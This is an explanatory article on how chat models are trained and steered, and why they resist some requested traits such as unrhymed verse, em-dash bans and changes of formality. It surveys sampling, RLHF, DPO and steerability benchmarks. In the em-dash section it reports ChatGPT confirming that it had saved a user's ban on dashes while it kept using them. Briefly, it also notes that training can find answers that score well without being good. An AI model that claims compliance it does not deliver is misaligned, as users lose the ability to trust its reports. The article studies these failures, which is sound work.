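# Why instruction-tuned language models resist some requested traits and fall into fixed answer styles

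## How a chat model is trained and how a prompt steers it

Through 2023, when users asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, for a poem that did not rhyme, it usually wrote rhyming quatrains. Pointing out the rhymes seldom helped, although the model could explain rhyme in a separate conversation.

Chat assistants are large language models (programs that predict text) that developers have trained further to follow instructions. They follow most instructions, but some requested traits are hard to obtain, and some habits of wording, layout or opinion persist after the user asks the model to drop them. In most proposed explanations, the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

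### Probability, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes out:

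$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model therefore also defines a probability distribution over complete continuations, such as every poem, essay or refusal that could follow a given prompt. To produce text, the software around the model picks one token, appends it, and has the model compute new probabilities from the longer text.

Suppose the first line of a poem ends in "night" and the model must supply the last word of the second line. Only three words are possible: "light" with probability 0.6, "moon" with 0.3 and "rain" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so every poem gets "light". Sampling picks a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about six poems in ten get "light".

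A setting called temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one (the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). This changes the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Entropy, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible words. It is zero when one word is certain, and for three words it peaks at 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

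| Temperature | "light" | "moon" | "rain" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Software that offers a temperature of exactly zero usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, because the formula is undefined at zero. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. In the example, a top-p threshold of 0.8 excludes "rain".

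None of these settings changes how the candidate words rank by probability. "Light" stays the most likely word at every temperature, and even at a temperature of 2 the couplet rhymes nearly half the time. Temperature changes how widely decoding explores the model's existing distribution, but it does not change the model's knowledge, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) puts it. Getting a reliably unrhymed poem requires a different distribution, which means either training the model or changing the text it continues.

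### From base model to chat model

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly web text, so it continues whatever document it is given. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued into executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Because of post-training, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

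Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict only the answer. Training rewards the model for matching the example answer's opening phrase, length and bullet points as well as its content. It doesn't reward a different answer of the same quality unless the dataset happens to contain it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly ten thousand examples, mainly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which came from other language models.

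For many qualities, people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write or define one, so developers also collect comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Lambert notes that models did the judging for most of the popular open datasets now in use. The basic format records which answer won but not the reason, which could have been accuracy, warmth or a tidy layout.

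In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these verdicts. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices as follows:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The reward model is trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and only the difference between the scores matters.

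The chat model then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Credit now attaches to the complete answer, whatever its wording, and the model receives negative signals as well as positive ones. The difficulty is that the reward model only stands in for human judgement. Under enough pressure, training will find answers that score well without being good. Developers guard against this by charging the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. What they maximise, averaged over prompts x, is

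$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. If training moved the three-word example from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the divergence would be about 0.33 bits. The number β sets the price of that movement. A large β holds the model close to where it started, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. (Some papers write this the other way up. In Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The model that maximises this quantity reweights the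 reference model's answers exponentially by their reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with a simpler set-up. The usual RLHF set-up keeps four models in memory at once, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and generates new answers at every step. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparison pairs. For each pair, the loss compares how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer with how much it has raised that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. Training aims to widen this gap in favour of the chosen answer. Both answers can lose probability while the gap widens, provided the rejected one loses more, and Lambert describes this as a frequent outcome. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which the rater may never have seen.

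A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program compares a final number with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tone and layout don't affect the reward unless developers add small extra rewards, as some do for keeping to a required format or to one language. Programs can also check certain instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, but they cannot determine whether a reply sounds sardonic. Because these programs are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty from this stage.

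The whole sequence can be seen in Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) describe how the "Think" version was trained in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions, all generated by two other models. DPO then used about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning followed on about 105,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The developers also trained a version called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

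Commercial training recipes are longer, and companies publish few details. According to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers now train specialised models for separate skills before training a final model to imitate them all. Some companies also train for personality. Amanda Askell of the AI company Anthropic has described a procedure in which the model writes questions related to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. This ranking replaces the human comparisons.

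### What a prompt changes

A prompt changes the text on which the model's next-token probabilities depend, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In a chat model, that text always includes more than the user's question, because software puts the conversation into a chat template. The template labels each passage as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. Developers use the same template throughout post-training, so the markers alone make the trained assistant's manner more likely, even before the user has asked for anything.

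An instruction in the user's turn works because the model was post-trained on a great many requests followed by answers that complied. Adding "do not rhyme" to the prompt might change the probabilities in the example above to 0.05 for "light", 0.7 for "moon" and 0.25 for "rain". But the word "poem" and any rhyme the model has already produced also affect the probabilities. If the instruction only lowers "light" from 0.6 to 0.5, half the couplets will still rhyme.

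A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the first user message, usually hidden from the user. It stays at the start of the text, so it affects every later turn. Lambert's example tells the model to answer everything in the style of a pirate, but system prompts in real use more often supply the date or correct an unwanted behaviour. A few models also accept specific settings in the system prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, let the developer set reasoning effort to low, medium or high. These models have been trained to respond to such settings, but they may not have been trained to follow an arbitrary request about style.

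With in-context examples, the user shows the model a trait instead of naming it. Three unrhymed poems in the prompt make a fourth more probable, because text that follows a pattern tends to continue it. The method works on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, and it became a standard way to adapt models around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, before instruction tuning was common. The model also tends to copy traits that the user did not intend. If all three poems are short and about the sea, the fourth probably will be too.

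A persona description ("you are a retired sea captain with no patience for fools") changes who is supposed to be speaking. It can change vocabulary, opinions and manners together because they go together in the training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In Anthropic's account, the user is talking to this character in a dialogue that the model is completing. If this account is right, a persona description asks for a move away from a character that training has strongly favoured. The account is still a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, although its proponents cite evidence from behaviour and from studies of models' internal workings.

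Base models respond to the same techniques, but the user has to supply the beginning of a document in which the wanted text would naturally come next, such as a page heading from an anthology of free verse. Given only an order such as "Write an unrhymed poem", a base model might add more exercises, as if the line came from a school worksheet. Lambert gives a similar example, "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with questions about Germany and Italy. A base model can even serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like the transcript of a helpful conversation. With a chat model, the plain order is enough to get a poem, but post-training has already tilted the model's output distribution towards a particular manner of answering, and a request for some other manner has to overcome that tilt.

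The methods described so far steer a model through its prompt. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use activation steering, in which they add a vector to the model's activations while it runs.

### The characteristics at issue

Some of the traits that people try to set in these ways are mechanical, such as length, rhyme, headings, bullet points and dashes. A reader can check most of these at a glance. Tone is harder to define. Lambert illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while the other starts with sympathy and gives much the same advice.

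Disposition means a tendency that holds across subjects, such as caution, agreeableness or readiness to disagree, and a single answer is only weak evidence of it. Opinion covers questions on which reasonable people differ. In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, a steering prompt may tell the model to put individual autonomy and personal choice first, even where this conflicts with what it would otherwise recommend. They accept that a model can have a default. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, and should then switch to vegan ones.

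Variety is a property of the model's distribution of answers, so it can't be seen in any single answer. If a hundred people ask for a joke and all receive the same one, each may be satisfied. A rater who compares two answers to a single prompt has little chance of noticing this repetition, and the standard recipe rewards each answer without regard to the model's answers to other people. The KL penalty protects variety only indirectly, by keeping the model close to a reference model that may be more varied.

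## What counts as a steerability failure and how it is measured

A model is steerable on a characteristic to the extent that its output matches what the user asked for and stays the same in other respects. A model asked to shorten a letter fails if the new version is still too long. It also fails if the letter is the right length but has become stiff and formal, which is a side effect, meaning a change the user didn't request.

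### Failures of other kinds

Some disappointing answers come from a lack of capability. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two by splitting the user's shortfall into a sum. If r scores how well an output serves the user's purpose, then

$$r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{user}} = \underbrace{(r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{model}})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{user}})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

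where r_best is the score of the best possible output, r_model that of the best output this model can produce, and r_user that of the output the user actually gets. A model that knows no Welsh can't write a Welsh sonnet, however good the prompt, and its shortfall is a producibility gap. A model that writes good unrhymed verse on one attempt in fifty has a steerability gap.

Vafa and colleagues measured the second gap alone by asking people to make a model reproduce one of its own outputs. In the text version of the study, five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style. Participants saw both versions of a headline and had five attempts to get the model to reproduce the rewrite, but their prompts could not include its new words. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target than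 the first only about half the time, as expected by chance. The ban on the new words makes the task harder than ordinary use, and some failures must come from how people described the style rather than from the models.

A model can also pass an instruction-following test without being steerable. Many such tests score each answer as right or wrong, which works for a request for fewer than 100 words but poorly for "make this slightly more formal". A checker that tests only whether formality rose will pass both a light edit and a page of legal prose, and it will miss a doubling in length. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) add in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that benchmarks built from real chats contain mostly common requests. People often want a text made more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter, so a model can score well without handling the rarer combination.

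Sometimes the company that trained a model wants it to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults, which include tone, depth and format, apply only until someone asks for something else. By OpenAI's own standard, a model fails if it keeps using bullet points after the user has asked it to stop, or if it won't roast a user who has asked for a roasting, even though the default is to avoid abuse. Only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so a model that ignores a hint to change its factual stance is behaving as intended. OpenAI accepts that its released models do not fully match the Model Spec, and that training can accidentally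 teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

A model that picks one sensible reading of an ambiguous request hasn't failed just because the user meant another. "Make it punchier", for example, could mean shorter sentences, stronger verbs or fewer qualifications. Evaluators measuring steerability have to decide what a request means before they can count failures.

### Reminders and other hard cases

A definition of steerability failure can include how much steering the user is allowed. For example, a model that writes tersely only after three reminders is steerable within four turns but not within one, and it is less steerable than a model that complies immediately. Dierking and colleagues similarly count it as a loss of steerability when a perspective appears only in response to stronger or less natural prompting.

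Reminders may not work as well as this example assumes. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, borrows its terms from control theory. A value is reachable from a conversation opening if some series of user messages leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every opening, or in practice from at least 90% of openings. The researchers asked three small chat models for stories at a set level of formality between 0 and 1. After each miss, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave it the requested and actual scores.

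Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples at the start, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The stories often overshot the target instead of settling on it, so a model that has improved after three reminders may well get worse after a fourth.

Controllability also doesn't guarantee that a model's output matches the request. A model that produced a formality of 0.8 when asked for 0.2, and 0.2 when asked for 0.8, would still reach both values. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately check calibration, which is how closely the output follows the requested number. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could both cover the whole range, but Qwen3-4B followed the request more closely, with a median error of 0.09.

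Another awkward case is a model that can produce only one text. It has no steerability gap under Vafa and colleagues' definition, since every user gets the best it can do. They accept this result and conclude that evaluators need to report what a model can produce as well as how well people can steer it. A model that returns the user's text unchanged raises a similar problem for measures of side effects, because it never causes any.

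### Steering error as a distance

Chang and colleagues account for partial success and side effects by representing the source text, the user's goal and the model's output as points in a space. Each axis is an attribute, such as reading difficulty or formality, and runs from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the output to the goal.

Suppose the first axis is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source is at (0.3, 0.5) and the goal at (0.7, 0.5), so the user wants a harder text that is exactly as formal as before. On the researchers' scale, that means going from roughly a sixth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level in American schools. The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.8). The steering error is

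$$\sqrt{(0.7-0.6)^2 + (0.5-0.8)^2} = \sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$$

This error has two parts. Along the line from source to goal, the output stops 0.1 short of a requested move of 0.4. Dividing one by the other gives the miscalibration, 0.25. The output also lies 0.3 away from that line, although the user asked for no change in that direction. The model moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, in total, and dividing 0.3 by this figure gives the orthogonality, 0.71. In general,

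$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e_{\parallel}|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{|e_{\perp}|}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

where z₀ is the source, z* the goal and ẑ the output, and e∥ and e⊥ are the parts of the error along the requested direction and at right angles to it. Other outputs for the same request would score as follows.

| Output | What the model did | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
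|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Stopped short and raised formality | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | Hit the reading level but raised formality | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | Overshot the reading level | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | Copied the source | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

The copied text has no orthogonality because nothing moved, but the failure shows in its miscalibration. Miscalibration does not distinguish stopping short from going too far. For example, an output at (0.5, 0.5) would also score 0.50. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, where it also covers confident falsehoods, outputs that are too alike and inappropriate refusals.

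When a request covers several attributes, high orthogonality can mean either that the model changed something it should have left alone or that it carried out only part of the request. Suppose the user wants a text's reading level and formality both raised from 0.3 to 0.6, and the model raises the reading level to 0.6 but leaves formality at 0.3. The model has changed nothing the user wanted to keep, but the direction of its change is 45 degrees from the requested one, so orthogonality is 0.71.

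### What the rewriting test found

The main test used four attributes that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and word count. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which depends on sentence and word length. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

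Chang and colleagues drew 64 source texts from a pool of news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and gave each one 32 goals, making 2,048 pairs. They spread the sources and goals as evenly as they could over the space of attribute values, so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones. Each goal changed three of the four attributes. For example, a prompt might ask for a text that was longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. To avoid penalizing models for the vagueness of these words, the researchers sorted goals and outputs into the same broad bands before scoring. The standard prompt also told the model not to change anything else, even if the prose became awkward.

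The tests covered OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, and versions of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs placed at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Within model families, larger models made changes closer to the requested size: median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with model size, and its median for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.718.

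Some of that figure probably reflects unevenly fulfilled requests, since every goal had three parts. There is more direct evidence of side effects in requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, where harder texts tended to be more formal too. Llama-3.3-70B also had a lower error when the user wanted both attributes to move in the same direction (0.404) than when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal (0.535). The two usually go together in ordinary writing, though neither formula requires it.

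Rewording the prompt only partly helped. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the instruction to leave everything else unchanged and adding specific editing advice reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every wording. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the researchers keep the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With only four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, beating a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce better answers than it usually gave, so at least part of its error was what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap. However, the method takes a lot of computation, since each doubling of N reduced the median error by at most 0.031, and it requires a program that can score every attempt.

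The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded low steering error. This experiment was simpler, with two attributes (reading difficulty and formality) and one requested change at a time.

| Llama-3.1-8B, mean scores | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
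| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training made the model much better at changing a text by the right amount, but orthogonality did not improve. Its low starting value is misleading because, before training, the model copied the source word for word in 13% of cases, which avoided side effects. After training, the copying disappeared. Rewarding low orthogonality alone reduced it to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, so a model can learn to avoid side effects while getting worse at making the requested change.

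Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in orthogonality between requests that move the two attributes together and requests that move them apart from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap shrank mainly because scores on the easier requests worsened, from 0.216 to 0.322, while scores on the harder ones barely changed. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to control the two attributes separately.

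### Limits of the formulas, and newer models

Scores computed by formula are easy to check, but they can differ from a reader's judgment. After training, the model made one news story less formal by changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and adding many other adverbs and interjections. These fillers raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33 and the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the chatty version almost three school grades harder, but the measure counts the increase as a side effect.

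To check the formulas, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to compare originals with rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, about 73% on reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. A small model is an imperfect judge, so the formulas may be more accurate than these figures suggest. The study excludes tone and personality, which have no such formulas.

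The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and results from 2026 cover only some of the same questions. Cheng and colleagues found that control over formality improved with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Newer commercial models come fairly close to the requested length, which is the easiest attribute to check. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports length deviations of 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5-mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, with 38 samples per model. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested control over language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail, and found that it often weakened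 as the requests became more specific. None of these studies repeats the four-attribute test on the strongest current models, so the error of about 0.45 may not apply to them.

### How far a prompt moves a model from its baseline

Measuring distance from a goal requires a numerical target, which is hard to set for a trait such as agreeableness. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) instead measure how far a prompt moves the model from its normal behaviour. They first ask the model whether it would say statements such as "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others". Its yes-or-no answers give a baseline profile for the trait, which is an estimated distribution over how likely the model is to display it. They then add k statements expressing the trait, or its opposite, to the system prompt as principles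 to follow, and repeat the questions. They call k the steering budget.

The steerability index for the positive direction is

$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+}, \hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}$$

Here p is the baseline profile and p_k⁺ is the profile after k positive statements. p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the profiles of a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is zero if the prompt has no effect and can be negative if the prompt shifts the model's answers in the opposite direction. A matching formula covers the negative direction.

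Prompts with a single statement moved Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. The figures were 0.10 and 0.31 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and 0.12 and 0.15 for IBM's Granite-13B. Adding more statements generally moved a model further, but Phi-3-medium in particular sometimes moved back as the list grew.

Miehling and colleagues attribute this asymmetry both to skewed baselines and to resistance in particular directions, but the index doesn't fully separate the two. If each profile is simplified to a single number and a model starts at 0.8 on agreeableness, a prompt that raises it to 0.9 scores 0.1, and one that lowers it to 0.3 scores 0.5. The second score is five times the first, but the upward prompt covered half of the available distance and the downward prompt five-eighths, so much of the apparent asymmetry in this example comes from the starting point.

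The method shows where the model started, which steering error, as a distance from a goal, doesn't take into account. But unlike steering error, it can't detect overshoot, because the user specifies a direction and no stopping point, or side effects, because each statement belongs to only one trait. Yes-or-no answers may also differ from what the model would write freely, as Miehling and colleagues acknowledge. Real groups of people can also serve as the target. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested steering towards the outlooks of particular communities and found some models more than 15 percentage points short of human-level alignment.

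### Narrow defaults, lost steerability, and "can't" versus "won't"

Steerability loss means that explicit instructions to take a different perspective have become less effective. A skewed default is not in itself a steerability failure. Dierking and colleagues use the term default collapse for cases where the prompt specifies no perspective and a model's answers concentrate on one, rarely expressing the alternatives. An answer can favour that perspective openly or through the views it mentions and how it frames them. A model with a collapsed default can still be steerable. For example, it might favour independence whenever someone asks for career advice but still make a good case for family duty on request. Another model might give balanced advice by default and fail at steerability because it keeps giving balanced advice after the user has asked for one side.

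"Loss" also implies that a model was once more steerable. Chang et al. and Miehling et al. measured finished models, so their scores show how steerable those models were, but not whether training had made them less so.

Mode collapse is separate from both. It occurs when a model is given the same prompt repeatedly and returns only a few of the many valid answers. Ten essays that all favour independence but argue for it differently would show a narrow default without much repetition.

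Dierking and colleagues distinguish two ways an explicit instruction can fail. In a "can't" failure, the model cannot tell which of the available answers matches the requested perspective. In a "won't" failure, it can identify the matching answer but gives a different one. To tell these failures apart, the researchers describe the perspective and ask the model which answer expresses it, without asking the model to adopt it. A "won't" failure need not involve an open refusal, since the model may just answer in its usual way.

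This kind of "can't" is narrower than what Vafa and colleagues count as a lack of capability. A model might reliably identify the terser of two paragraphs but still be unable to write a terse one. The best-of-N results don't fit neatly under either label, because the model did produce answers close to the request, but too rarely to help a user who asks only once.

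## Fixed styles that persist against instructions

### Unrhymed poems

The unrhymed poem became a standard example of a trait that a model can produce but rarely does, because the request is short and anyone can check the result. Every week for about a year, mostly in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen gave ChatGPT the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem" and nearly always got rhymed verse. After a complaint, ChatGPT could correctly list the rhyming words and then write another rhyming poem.

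Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the rhyming. Branwen gave the opening "Below is a non-rhyming poem in free verse" to davinci-002, an older and much weaker OpenAI model with little or no instruction training. It wrote a muddled poem about pizza that didn't rhyme. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, continued the same opening with a poem whose last stanza rhymed "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal". This comparison uses only one sample from each model. Users also reported in 2023 that Anthropic's Claude did not have the same rhyming habit, so training a chat model doesn't always produce it.

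In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) came closer to a controlled test by asking three OpenAI models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who did not use rhyme or four-line stanzas. Each model wrote a poem for each of 300 short summaries, and most of the poems were in rhymed quatrains. When the researchers then filled GPT-4's prompt with 17 of Whitman's poems, only about 25% of the new poems left the rhymed or stanzaic form. In separate conversations, they told ChatGPT and GPT-4 that the poems had been in rhymed quatrains and should not be, but most of the next attempts used the same form.

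When asked for ten Whitman poems, GPT-4 reproduced five almost word for word. But a classifier trained to tell genuine Whitman from imitation was right on 199 of 200 test poems, even when GPT-4's prompt included 17 examples. The classifier's accuracy fell to 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%, when the imitations came from GPT-3 Curie, an older model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Whitman's poetry. Fine-tuning a weaker model therefore produced imitations that were harder to detect than those from a stronger model with a very long prompt.

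The 25% figure is rougher than the others because Sawicki and colleagues judged the poems themselves, in what they call a preliminary experiment. The summaries also described poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, and the researchers suspect GPT-4 did worse on subjects Whitman never wrote about. Asking for Whitman's style is also less direct than forbidding rhyme, and they forbade rhyme only in the follow-up conversations.

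Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles. About 90% contained at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of a sample of published human poems. Quatrains made up 60% of GPT-4's stanzas and 17% of the human ones. Some of the requested forms, such as the sonnet, call for rhyme, so these figures mainly describe a default style. Sometimes the default replaced the requested form, as when GPT-4 was asked for a limerick about social commentary and wrote five quatrains of rhymed couplets. GPT-4 was much better at line counts, and nearly all its sonnets had exactly 14 lines.

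ChatGPT improved during 2024. Branwen put its success rate on the unrhymed poem at close to half by then, up from zero, but warned that each prompt needs about ten attempts to tell a real improvement from luck. In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, a page of drafts for a poem begun in 2022, Branwen dates the recovery of model-written poetry to late 2024 and 2025, and attributes it mainly to reasoning models, which can revise their work before answering, and to deliberate efforts by AI companies to fix the problem. Branwen's claim there that the first ChatGPT could only rhyme is slightly too strong, since one of the ChatGPT drafts on the page barely rhymes, although its prompt opened with two rhymed stanzas.

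For the finished version, Branwen asked 2025 models for ten possible continuations, a critique of each and at least two rewrites, then combined the work of four models. In April 2026 Branwen wrote an elegy with Claude, GPT and Kimi that moves from Old English alliterative verse to blank verse and then free verse. Recent models can write in forms other than the rhymed quatrain, but both projects required long prompting and human selection. Branwen did not measure how often a current model uses another form when simply asked to.

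### The em dash

Users also complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they told it not to. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user said that they had banned the dash and ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed saving the preference, but it used more dashes in the same conversation. Another user selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove its em dash, but the replacement also had one.

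OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users banned them in their custom instructions, which apply across conversations. Until then the chatbot had ignored the request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported. Some of the earlier failures may have occurred because changes to custom instructions affected only conversations started afterwards, a limitation mentioned in OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025). That can't explain failures to follow bans stated in the conversation itself.

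Gizmodo also noted that OpenAI had only given users a way to turn em dashes off, and had not made ChatGPT use fewer by default. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured both how often models use em dashes by default and how they respond to a ban. Twelve models wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without any style instruction and then with an instruction to avoid markdown, the plain-text symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the models also wrote a third set with the added instruction "Do not use em dashes." The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for those four, and the share that disappeared between the first set and the third.

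| Model | No style instruction | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 100% |

In these essays, Claude Opus 4.6 uses many em dashes by default but drops them all on request. GPT-4.1 has a similar default, but a direct ban removed only two-thirds of its dashes. GPT-5.4 rarely uses them by default, so by early 2026 OpenAI had a model with both a different default and better compliance. All three defaults are within the human range. Eight published essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

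Freeburg interprets the em dashes that survive a ban on markdown as markdown leaking into prose. But the em dash is ordinary punctuation, so a model that keeps using it after being told to avoid headings and bullets has not broken that instruction. Only the third set of essays shows a model failing to follow instructions. The samples are also small, with ten essays per condition. In the main run of twelve models, GPT-5.4's default rate was 1.43.

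### Overused phrases and names

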